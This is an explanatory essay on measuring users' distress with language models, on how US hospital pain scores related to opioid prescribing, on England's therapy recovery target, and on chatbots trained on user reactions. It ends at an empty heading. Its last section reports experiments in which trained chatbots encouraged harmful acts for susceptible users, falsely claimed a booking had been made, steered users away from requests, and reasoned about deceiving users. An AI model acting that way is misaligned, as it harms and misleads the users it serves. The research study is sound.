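A developer can also give the text to a general-purpose language model and ask it to rate the writer's distress from 0 to 100. This needs no special training, and the model takes context into account. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps doing things they are supposed to enjoy but finds that "nothing lands anymore". This describes a symptom of depression without using any word that a dictionary would list under sadness.

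### Agreement with readers and agreement with writers

Language models judge emotional content much as readers do. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of emotional words and pictures with people's ratings. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the correlation was often 0.9 or higher. But this doesn't test whether a model can tell what a writer feels, because a single word such as "funeral" doesn't express a particular writer's feelings.

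El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much less accurate software is when its predictions are compared with speakers' own reports of their emotions instead of observers' ratings. They trained models on podcast speech that listeners had labelled, then tested them on 273 monologues of about two minutes each. Observers had rated short segments of each monologue, and the speakers had rated their own emotions straight after talking. The table gives results for one model that used only the transcript and one that used only the sound. The measure of agreement resembles a correlation but is also lower when predictions are consistently too high or too low.

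| What the software predicted | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| How positive or negative, from the words | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| How positive or negative, from the voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| How calm or excited, from the words | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| How calm or excited, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |

Some of the drop may come from comparing segments with whole monologues, but human observers also judged the speakers' feelings poorly. When El-Tawil's team averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue, their agreement with the speakers was only 0.35 on how positive or negative the speaker felt, and there was no agreement on how calm or excited the speaker felt. The transcript model judged speakers almost as well as people did.

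Predictions were far more accurate when the subject mattered to the speaker. A language model rated the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5. Agreement between the same model's predictions of how positive or negative speakers felt and the speakers' own ratings was 0.8 for monologues rated 5 and near zero for those rated 1 or 2. No outside expert checked the significance ratings, so the 0.8 needs confirming. If it is confirmed, software could estimate the student's feelings fairly well while they write about the rent, but hardly at all once the chatbot has moved them on to their essay.

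Readers can also miss emotions that writers believe they have shown. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to label 729 of their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. A reader who found all the writer's labels and added no others would score 1. The language models averaged 0.40. Human readers averaged 0.32 when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 when they differed on at least two of these. People and models both did badly at recognizing relief, which the maker of a comforting chatbot would want to detect.

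The models in that test date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The writers also labelled what they thought each post expressed, sometimes months after writing it, so the labels don't directly measure what they had felt.

### Comparing words with feelings at the time

A developer wants to know whether the student is unhappier than other students, and also whether they feel worse tonight than last week. Testing whether software can detect that change requires repeated samples of what each person writes or says, along with their own reports of how they felt at about the same time.

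Counting the emotion words in people's posts has failed to show how they feel. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) combined four studies in which 311 young adults reported their feelings through the day and let the researchers see their Facebook posts. People's feelings did not predict the emotion words in their posts, and those words did not predict how they felt afterward. When the researchers simulated much larger numbers of observations, relationships appeared, but in three of six analyses they ran in the wrong direction. Judges who read the posts could predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained information that the word counts did not capture.

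The same is true of speech. For *The Language of Well-Being* (2020), Jessie Sun and colleagues had students wear a device that recorded 30-second samples of their day and report their emotions four times a day for a week. LIWC, a program that counts words by category, scored the emotion in their speech. Across 1,579 matched observations from 185 students, these scores had no reliable relationship with the emotions the students reported. The study could have detected an association of about 0.12. Students felt happier when they talked more, so the amount they talked was more informative than their emotion words.

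People who listened to the recordings did better, but they tracked changes in positive emotion (0.37) more closely than changes in negative emotion (0.16). They also couldn't reliably tell which students had felt worse on average over the week. They could hear the students' tone of voice, an advantage a text chatbot doesn't have.

Language models do much better than word counts. Ringwald and colleagues studied 108 adults who recorded a one-minute diary on about 15 days, describing the most significant event of the day and how they had felt. Each evening they also filled in a questionnaire. Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the scores. For negative emotion, the averages correlated at 0.43 with daily changes in each person's own reports and at 0.61 with differences between people. Results were weaker for other problems,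 such as impulsiveness. *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries*, which appears to draw on the same 108 people, reports a similar correlation (0.45) for daily changes in depression.

If the scores follow bell curves, software with a correlation of 0.43 would correctly pick the worse of two days in one person's life about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a correlation of 0.61, it would correctly pick the unhappier of two people about 71% of the time. That is accurate enough to find patterns in thousands of diaries, but it is a poor basis for deciding how one student feels on a particular night.

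Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, tested GPT-5.2 on 3,556 days of voice diaries from 279 South Korean call-centre workers. The workers also rated their daily stress from 0 to 10. Background information such as age, personality and earlier depression scores explained 13.2% of the variation in these ratings. Adding LIWC scores raised this to 16.9%, and adding GPT-5.2's scores instead raised it to 30.4%. LIWC may have been at a disadvantage because it doesn't support Korean, so the researchers had to run it on machine translations.

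In both diary studies, the researchers asked people to talk about how they felt. Jeong's team asked the call-centre workers to describe their stress at midday and in the evening, and to rate it just after speaking. The software therefore only had to judge how bad the stress was from a description of it, which a chatbot doesn't have when someone asks for help with an essay.

A deeper limitation is that these studies use people's own reports as the right answer. If the student plays down their dread in the diary and again on the rating scale, the two will match, and the match will count as a success for the software. The correlations therefore can't show whether software detects masked distress.

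Jeong and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this question. Experts reviewed 66 errors in which the software had found more stress than the label it was checked against, and they attributed 35 to the label's limitations. Some workers may have expressed more stress aloud than they admitted on a form, although the experts could also have read too much into the transcripts. Such a mismatch is a good reason for a chatbot to ask again, but a much weaker reason to overrule the student's answer.

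### Groups, voices and faces

An average correlation can hide large differences between groups. In 2024, Sunny Rai and colleagues compared the Facebook language of 868 Black and white Americans matched by age and gender. Earlier research had found that depressed people say "I" more often, but Rai's team found this only in the white participants. Their models also predicted depression less well for Black participants, even when trained only on Black participants' posts, so collecting more varied data may not be enough. Black users may express depression differently, or may write about it less on Facebook. A chatbot that relied on these markers would overlook more distress in Black users.

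Adding a camera wouldn't solve the problem. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether faces reveal emotions and concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. People can also control their faces, as some of Gross's students did to hide their disgust at the amputation film.

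### What people keep from clinicians

Trained listeners who know a person well are often misled too. In a survey of 547 therapy clients that Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber published in 2016, 93% said they had lied to their therapist. The most common lie, told by 54%, was to minimize how bad they really felt, and 31% had hidden or lied about thoughts of suicide. The clients were volunteers, and a single lie in years of therapy counted, so the survey doesn't show how much clients mislead their therapists in a typical session.

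Blanchard and Farber later asked 66 clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts why they had done so. About 70% feared practical consequences, above all being admitted to hospital against their will. Shame was the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced. These clients knew how they felt and had considered what might happen if they answered honestly.

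Catherine McHugh and colleagues pooled 71 studies in 2019 and found that only about 41% of people who later died by suicide had disclosed suicidal thoughts. In 2003, Katie Busch and colleagues reviewed the records of 76 patients who had died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving. Among those whose last answer about suicidal thoughts was recorded, 78% had denied having them.

These figures show that a calm answer, even to a direct question from a professional, is weak evidence of safety. It doesn't follow that most suicidal people deny it when asked. Patients who disclose suicidal thoughts get more help and closer supervision, which probably saves some of them, so people who said no are overrepresented among the deaths. Some of those who said no may also have had no such thoughts when asked, perhaps months before they died.

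People may hide their distress from one listener and reveal it to another. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who died by suicide in February 2025. Her family knew she was anxious and sleeping badly. According to her mother, the woman's parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend searched the woman's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT about what she was going through. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it.

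Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from confiding in other people. One case can't establish that, because without the chatbot she might have told no one. Her messages to it were explicit, and the difficulty was that they didn't reach anyone who could help. Her therapist's impression and her chat log would have led to very different estimates of her distress on the same day. Software that works well on conversations with a chatbot may therefore fail on conversations with a doctor, or vice versa.

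Chatbots could alert somebody in such cases, but most alerts would be wrong. NPR cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 in every million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly, so about one alert in eight would be right. If an alert only leads the chatbot to ask a careful question, the false alarms do little harm. If it sends police to the user's home, users will have the same reason to hide their distress from a chatbot as Blanchard and Farber's clients had for hiding it from their therapists.

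### When the estimate is too high

Software can also overestimate distress. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, split 472 Reddit posts into short pieces and sent them one at a time to a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as if a user were gradually telling their story. After each message, they estimated the level of user distress represented inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers rather than its replies.

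These estimates tended to be higher than the human ratings. For messages from posts that human raters had judged to contain no distress, the probe indicated no distress only 17.6% of the time, mild distress 55.4% of the time, and more severe distress the rest of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the raters had seen the whole post, while the probe had only the part of the story told so far.

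The model's replies also changed with the probe's estimate of distress. When the probe indicated no distress, 35.8% of replies taught the user something, such as facts about their situation or skills for dealing with it. When it indicated moderate or severe distress, only 8.3% did. Teaching also declined in a second small model, OLMo-3-7B. Direct advice became less common only in OLMo. Llama offered more validation as estimated distress rose, but the human coders who checked the validation labels often disagreed about what counted.

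In one conversation, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend was pregnant asked what to buy and where to find parenting courses. The model's list of suggestions began with staying calm, and the reply ended with an assurance that he would be an amazing dad. When the researchers gave the same model the whole post at once, it suggested parenting courses, financial planning and talking to a trusted adult.

This pattern is sometimes reasonable. Someone in a panic may not be able to take in an explanation, and a message that is mostly about feelings may not call for one. The researchers had also instructed the models to be warm and keep their replies short, which leaves little room for teaching. They didn't test whether changing the distress estimate would change the replies, so something else about the messages could explain both the estimates and the replies. But if overestimates do reduce teaching, they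 could keep the student from learning the fact that helped them most, that eviction takes months.

### What a transcript leaves out

Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (*JMIR Mental Health*) that better text analysis won't be enough to judge whether a chatbot has harmed someone. A settled person and an agitated one can write much the same thing. In psychiatry, the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least, while someone whose thoughts are hard to follow may be no danger to anyone. Harm can also happen outside the conversation, as when a user sleeps less or stops seeing friends, even if every message in the log looks acceptable.

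Most safety tests grade a single reply or the last reply in a short exchange. Some of Morrin's remedies would have these tests cover whole conversations and report how risk develops from one message to the next. Morrin also wants researchers to check short tests against much longer conversations, since real crises can build up over hundreds of messages. These changes would describe the chatbot's behaviour better, but the user's state would still be unknown.

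The other remedies collect information about the person. After a conversation, researchers could ask users how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider evidence against them, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to keep chatting. They could then find out how the users slept and what they did next. For rarer and more serious harms, Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients consent to donate their transcripts for researchers to link to health records such as hospital admissions.

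Each source of information has gaps. A student who masks their distress in the chat can also mask it on a questionnaire, although they have less reason to if the chatbot never sees the answers. Hospital admissions don't depend on what the student chooses to report, but most distressed students are never admitted. People who agree to donate their transcripts probably differ from those who wouldn't want anyone to read them. Morrin's proposals need strict privacy protection partly because people who expect a stranger to read their conversations may stop writing candidly.

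## What happened when health care was scored on pain and satisfaction

Hospitals can ask patients about their pain instead of inferring it from what they write. From 2012 to 2017, a small part of American hospitals' income depended on the answers. There is some evidence that these payments raised pain scores, but little that they increased prescribing of opioids, the class of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone. Many doctors believed that the scores led them to prescribe too many opioids, at a time when opioid overdoses were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. If they were right, hospitals had already done what critics expect a chatbot trained on distress scores to do, which is to provide quick relief that leads to later harm.

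### Pain as a fifth vital sign

In the 1980s and 1990s, American doctors came to think they were undertreating pain. According to *At a Crossroads*, they began to ask why they used opioids for cancer pain but not for other chronic pain. In 1996 James Campbell of the American Pain Society proposed that staff treat pain as a fifth vital sign and check it as routinely as temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure. ACP Hospitalist (2014) quotes the society's argument that pain would be much more likely to be treated properly if staff assessed it with "the same zeal" as the other signs. *Pain as the fifth vital sign* explains that, although the other four signs don't depend on what the patient says, clinicians were supposed to accept patients' reports of pain and act on them. This would have helped the many patients whose doctors had disbelieved them.

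In 1999 the US Veterans Health Administration began requiring a pain rating from 0 to 10 at every clinical encounter. In a study published in 2006, Richard Mularski and colleagues tested the effect at a clinic in one of its medical centres. They compared the records of 300 visits to the clinic's 15 primary care providers before the change with those of 300 visits after it.

| What the record showed | Before | After |
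|---|---|---|
| The provider asked about or described the pain | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| The provider examined the patient for pain | 26.3% | 26.0% |
| A new painkiller | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| A change to an existing painkiller | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Another treatment for pain | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| A plan to follow up | 10.0% | 8.7% |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. After the change, 79 of the patients rated their pain at 4 or more, and 52% of them got no new treatment for it at that visit. One clinic may not represent the rest, and a sample of this size could have missed a rise of several percentage points in new painkillers. Still, the staff seem to have treated pain much as before, even though they now had a number for every patient's pain. Like the therapists who never opened their feedback reports, they had no particular reason to use the information.

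The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, could apply more pressure. In 1999, ACCC's *New JCAHO standards focus on pain management* reported that the commission covered 80% of American hospitals, with 98% of the beds. A pain charity in Wisconsin won a three-year foundation grant in 1997, partly to get pain into the accreditation standards, and the new standards followed in 2001. They required hospitals to have policies for assessing and treating pain, a point that David Baker, a Joint Commission executive, later stressed in defending them.

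### Payment for patients' answers

In 2006 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, launched a national survey of people who had recently left hospital. *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (CMS, 2016) gives the wording of its three questions on pain. CMS first asked patients whether they had needed medicine for pain during their stay, and 73% said they had. It then asked those patients how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often staff did "everything they could" to help with it, with answers from never to always.

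The survey avoided some of the problems of a chatbot that asks for a rating at the end of a conversation. Patients got it between two days and six weeks after they went home, when no nurse was waiting for the answer, and relatives couldn't fill it in for them. But a patient who had been refused an opioid for good medical reasons might well say that staff had not done everything they could.

CMS began to publish each hospital's scores in 2008 and to use them in payment in October 2012. The sums were small. In fiscal year 2016, a hospital's total performance score affected 1.75% of its basic Medicare payments for inpatients. Patients' experience made up a quarter of that score, and pain was one of eight equal parts of patients' experience. The share that depended on pain was therefore about

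1.75% × 1/4 × 1/8 = 0.05%,

or roughly $550 for every $1 million. The rules also rewarded the hospital, not the doctor. CMS warned that the survey couldn't reliably compare wards or individual staff without much larger samples, and said that it didn't endorse such comparisons.

Clinicians nonetheless felt pressure. In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, several said that the payment rule and the idea of pain as a fifth vital sign had encouraged inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor talked as if a hospital wouldn't get paid at all unless it controlled patients' pain. People respond to the incentive they believe they face, and this doctor believed far more was at stake than the actual 0.05% of payment.

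### How the questions disappeared

In November 2016, CMS (2016) announced that it would drop the pain questions from the payment formula, starting with fiscal year 2018. It said it was acting "in an abundance of caution" because providers had complained of pressure to prescribe, and that it knew of no scientific study linking the pain scores to opioid prescribing. It planned to keep publishing the scores because it had no other nationally comparable data on pain management or on disparities between patient groups.

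This was a sensible compromise, since it kept the measurement and removed the reward, but it didn't last. CMS's *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018) describes what happened next. The survey began asking patients who left hospital from January 2018 how often staff had talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it. Critics worried that even these new questions would encourage prescribing. In October 2018, Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, a law on the opioid crisis, and to comply with it CMS removed the new questions too, for patients who left hospital from October 2019.

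The U.S. Pain Foundation reported the objection that pain control is probably among the main concerns of hospital patients and their families. Dropping the pain questions also had a downside for patients whose pain is most likely to be discounted by staff, because after 2019 the survey could no longer show whether one group of patients reported uncontrolled pain more often than others.

### Whether the scores increased opioid prescribing

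The survey and the payments tied to its pain scores cannot have caused most of the rise in opioid prescribing. Prescriptions rose every year from the early 1990s to a peak in the early 2010s. Most of that rise came before the survey existed, and payment for pain scores began at about the time of the peak. CMS makes this argument in defence of its own survey, but the dates are not in dispute. The fifth vital sign campaign may still have contributed to the rise, since it began while prescribing was still climbing, and the payments may have slowed the later decline.

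In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Lee and colleagues found that Michigan hospitals that prescribed more opioids after surgery did not get better pain scores. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores* reports that the pain score was 69.5 in the fifth of the sample with the smallest prescriptions and 69.1 in the fifth with the largest. AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery* says that surgeons often prescribe far more than patients need. In one study, patients took only 28% of their pills.

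Results from smaller studies are mostly similar. Surgeons at one institution cut the opioids they prescribed after keyhole hip surgery by 56.5%, from the equivalent of about 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15. According to *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, patients' average rating of their pain control went from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5. Only 25 patients rated their care after the change, and ratings that high had little room to rise, though they could have fallen much further. Women who had given birth in one Midwestern health system reported much the same experience of pain care whether or not they had received opioids in hospital, but those who had received them gave the hospital a higher overall rating.

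These comparisons could all hide a real benefit of opioids to the scores, because people with worse pain get more opioids and are also more likely to say that staff didn't control their pain. The national survey asked how well staff controlled patients' pain in hospital, which pills taken at home can't change. Even if opioids don't raise scores, doctors who expect them to may prescribe more.

The best estimates of the payments' effects come from studies that compare hospitals over time. Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) summarizes one in which Liu, Gauri and Jindal matched similar groups of hospitals and compared how much each group's scores changed, so that trends affecting all hospitals would cancel out. Pain management was the only measure of patients' experience that improved in response to the payments, so they warned that dropping that measure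 might weaken the programme.

Other researchers, led by Irene Papanicolas, found no evidence that the incentives had meaningfully improved patients' experience, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patient Hospital Experience Improved Modestly*. A gain on one measure out of eight could easily disappear in an average. NBER's *Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs* tested whether hospitals improved more on a measure when improving it would earn them more money. They did on 7 of 15 measures, which suggests that hospitals respond to such payments, though unevenly.

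The result for pain has two opposite possible explanations. Nurses may have come more quickly when patients rang, or doctors may have prescribed more painkillers. Liu, Gauri and Jindal studied survey scores, not prescriptions, so their result can't show which explanation is right. The Michigan figures weakly support the first. A direct test would compare how opioid doses during hospital stays changed after October 2012 in hospitals that the payment rule covered and in similar hospitals that it didn't.

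### Satisfied patients who died sooner

Critics of satisfaction scores often cite a more alarming study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). It followed 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year and compared the most and least satisfied quarters, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care. In the following year, the most satisfied patients spent 8.8% more on health care and 9.1% more on prescription drugs, and had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. In a subsample of 36,428 people with death records covering 3.9 years on average, the risk of death was 26% higher among the most satisfied (95% interval 5% to 53%).

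One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain, though these scans seldom help. Another explanation is that very ill people appreciate their doctors more because they rely on them more. But the link with mortality became stronger, at 44%, when Fenton and colleagues excluded people who had both poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases.

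It is still hard to believe that satisfaction, or whatever doctors do to produce it, raises the risk of death by a quarter. The extra 9% of spending would have to be very dangerous. The satisfaction scale also didn't cover pain. Four of its five questions were about whether doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, which are unlikely to increase deaths. Some unmeasured difference in health probably accounts for much of the result. The study does establish that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether care keeps people alive, which is reason enough not to make it the only target.

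### Drug marketing and the pain campaign

Drug companies had a much larger stake in prescribing than any hospital had in its pain score. In the late 1990s, opioid manufacturers spread the false message that people in severe or chronic pain would not become addicted. They also took up the campaign for better pain treatment. *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis* describes how they used the idea of pain as a fifth vital sign to justify aggressive marketing and targeted veterans in particular. According to *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse*, people with industry funding or ties produced the educational material on pain that the Joint Commission promoted.

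Stronger evidence that marketing mattered comes from differences between states. When Purdue Pharma launched the opioid OxyContin in 1996, five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on special forms, with a copy for the authorities, and Purdue marketed the drug less there. Abby Alpert and colleagues reported in 2022 that overdose deaths afterward rose much more slowly in those five states than in the others. The forms themselves may have discouraged doctors from prescribing the drug, but the gap persisted after the states abandoned them. The fifth vital sign campaign and the Joint Commission's standards covered the whole country, so they can't easily explain why some states did so much worse.

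The standards may still have made the marketing more effective, because a salesperson's job is easier when hospitals have to show that they take pain seriously. In 2016, more than 60 organizations and experts wrote to the Joint Commission that its standards "foster dangerous pain control practices" (*The Joint Commission Defends Standards Under Fire as Opioid Abuse Grows*, 2016). The commission replied that treating pain doesn't always require drugs. Baker presented the rules as a response to a national outcry over undertreatment in *The Joint Commission Pain Standards*. Both sides have a point, since a rule can respond to a real problem and still help someone exploit it. New standards, which hospitals had to meet by January 2018, describe numerical pain scales as inadequate on their own and direct staff to assess how pain affects what patients can do (quoted in *Cancer pain assessment and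 management*).

### England's recovery target

England's NHS Talking Therapies programme, which treats anxiety and depression, uses a measure closer to a chatbot's distress score. The programme began in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies. Patients fill in the same two questionnaires at every session, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. The programme's long-standing target is for 50% of people who complete treatment to recover.

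*How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* sets out what counts as recovery. Patients must start with at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7, and end below both thresholds. Someone whose depression score falls from 10 to 9 can therefore count as recovered, while someone whose score falls from 21, which is severe, to 10 does not. A manager who cared only about the recovery target would prefer to admit the first patient.

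The manager would also care about when treatment stops. Suppose a patient starts at 10, has little anxiety, and doesn't respond to therapy, so their score at each session is equally likely to be 9, 10 or 11. If the therapist fixed the last session in advance, the patient would have a 1 in 3 chance of "recovering". If the therapist can stop at the first 9 within three sessions, the chance is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A chatbot that says good night when a user's distress happens to dip exploits the same kind of fluctuation.

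None of the studies of the programme cited here documents therapists acting on these incentives by coaching patients to give lower scores or ending treatment at a convenient moment. In 2022–23, 49.9% of those who completed treatment recovered, according to *A ‘Cultural Models’ Approach to Psychotherapy for Refugees and Asylum Seekers*. A national average so near the target could mean that services gamed the rule, but it could just as well mean that the target was realistic. Individual patients' final scores would be a better test. If services were gaming the rule, unusually many scores should fall just below the thresholds and unusually few just above.

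The NHS has since made it less useful to nudge patients' scores just below the recovery cutoff. For 2024–25 it set goals for "reliable" improvement and recovery, which require a drop in score that is unlikely to be due to chance. On the PHQ-9 that means at least 6 points, so going from 10 to 9 is no longer enough.

The clearest benefit of scoring is that the NHS finds out what happened to its patients. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* reports that services now know the outcome for 97% of people who finish treatment, defined as attending at least two sessions. Earlier services knew it for fewer than 40%, and patients with missing scores tend to have done worse. Suppose, for example, that 60% of patients with scores recover but only 30% of the rest do. A service with scores for 40% of its patients would report a recovery rate of 60%, when the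 true rate was 42%.

The programme also seems to have helped many people. *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders*, an account from its early years, found gains in employment and recovery rates approaching those in clinical trials. The employment figures are useful because politeness can affect a patient's answers on a form but not whether they have a job. But there was no untreated comparison group, and people tend to seek therapy when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway.

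### Prescribers and chatbots

Opioids and false reassurance both relieve people before anyone asks how they feel, and do their harm later. A patient who went home comfortable and became addicted six months later would already have given the hospital a good score, because the survey was done within six weeks. A chatbot developer who asks about distress the next morning is much less likely to catch harm that takes months.

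The hospital payments were a very weak incentive, though. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, hospitals didn't neglect everything else for a small bonus. Most doctors care whether their patients get better, and the payment didn't go to them personally. They also risk their licence if they prescribe recklessly, work with colleagues who may object, and often see the patient again. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and may get no information about what happened to the student after the conversation. Unless its developer also rewards other things, nothing in its training counteracts the incentive to raise the score.

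Mistaken beliefs about what raises scores matter less for a chatbot. Doctors may have prescribed opioids because they thought, perhaps wrongly, that patients would rate them higher for it. If opioids didn't raise pain scores, a system trained on those scores would have been unlikely to learn to prescribe them. But it would have tried far more variations than any hospital did and kept whichever raised the scores, including some that no doctor would have thought of or been willing to use.

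The harm from opioids was also measurable. Pharmacies record prescriptions and coroners record deaths, so CMS could compare both with the dates of its survey and debate what the comparison showed. If a chatbot talks thousands of students out of worrying about their rent, court records will show the resulting evictions but won't connect them to the chatbot conversations.

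## What AI systems learn from users' reactions

A chatbot's developer rarely learns whether a student was evicted, but can easily record whether the student liked a reply. Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots on such reactions, and other researchers have run similar experiments with simulated users. The results show which behaviour this kind of training makes more common, whereas the case against distress scores relied on predictions about this.

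### From a reaction to a reward

Developers can turn a user's reaction into a reward by treating it as a rating of the reply that prompted it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several ratings, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each rating affects how the trained model behaves.

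Most replies get no reaction from users, so developers need a way to predict how users would have reacted. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, built a reward model from a million examples of real conversations. The model estimated the chance that a reply would get a heart, so it could score replies that no user had seen. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

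Other researchers use a simulated user, which reacts to every reply. Both methods train the chatbot on predictions of how people will react, so it can earn reward by exploiting mistakes in those predictions as well as weaknesses in people.

### Encouragement for the users who reward it

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In one set of conversations, it acted as a therapist for simulated users who badly wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs. A copy of the same model rated each reply as the user would, and the researchers had designed these users to approve of replies that supported the harmful wish. They trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated replies, then repeated the process with the updated version. Within a few rounds, the chatbot encouraged users to go ahead and sometimes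 advised them how to do it.

The chatbot soon found the replies that users rewarded, even though it began with safe habits and could find them only through random variation in what it wrote. This makes the result less obvious than it may seem, given that the researchers had written users who reward bad advice.

In a second version of the experiment, 98% of the users gave sensible ratings and 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2% and to behave properly with everyone else. The background descriptions of the 2% included hints that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on those particular hints.

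If the same thing happened with distress ratings, a chatbot might give real help to users who rate their distress honestly and generic encouragement to the few who can be nudged into reporting less distress. Average ratings would hide this because so few users would be affected. In the experiment, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

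Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to stop the harmful encouragement but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly believed the chatbot had become much safer.

In the second, another model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better in the therapy conversations but had an odd effect in another set, where the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that always failed and users gave bad ratings when it admitted the failure. The chatbot had learned to claim that it had made the booking when trained without the filter, but with the filter it learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A chatbot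 that steers a student away from the rent and toward their essay does something similar. In both cases, the user stops asking for help that the chatbot can't easily give and never complains.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Its reasoning often also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit, but its replies didn't reveal this.

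Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave harmfully. But no real people took part, and each therapy conversation contained only one chatbot reply. The experiment shows that models can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of susceptible users if there is one, but it can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful.

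### Cheerfulness and early goodbyes

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. In all three, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but they varied the weight on predicted hearts. They then tested the versions by randomly assigning users of Meta's chatbot to one of them. Each version answered at least a million messages.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
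|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.72% | Comparison version |
| 0.1 | 1,097 (9.7% more) | 2.0% | 4% lower |
| 0.3 | 1,280 (28% more) | 2.8% | 16% lower |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, so it doesn't show that users found the replies less helpful. The smaller gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%.

When training put the heaviest weight on hearts, the chatbot received about 280 more hearts per million replies and said "bye" in about 20,800 more. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, although a goodbye had mostly been a sign that a satisfied user was leaving. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing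 them a wonderful day.

Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question. Many of the lost questions were probably filler, such as "How can I help you further?" But Han and colleagues give an example in which a user says they are unhappy. The original version invites the user to talk and ends by asking what is on their mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart also invites them to talk, but then says that tough times are temporary and ends with a list of support resources. Han and colleagues attribute its higher score to the resources and the missing question.

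A list of resources resembles the stock paragraph of helpline numbers that might discourage a student from confiding in a chatbot, though it may be what an unhappy person needs. This is only one example, and the experiment recorded heart reactions, so it can't show whether unhappy users who got such replies felt better or gave up on the conversation.

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People are most likely to bring up their feelings in these conversations, so a change that looks small across all of a chatbot's traffic may be much larger in conversations about distress.

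### Comfort in place of solutions

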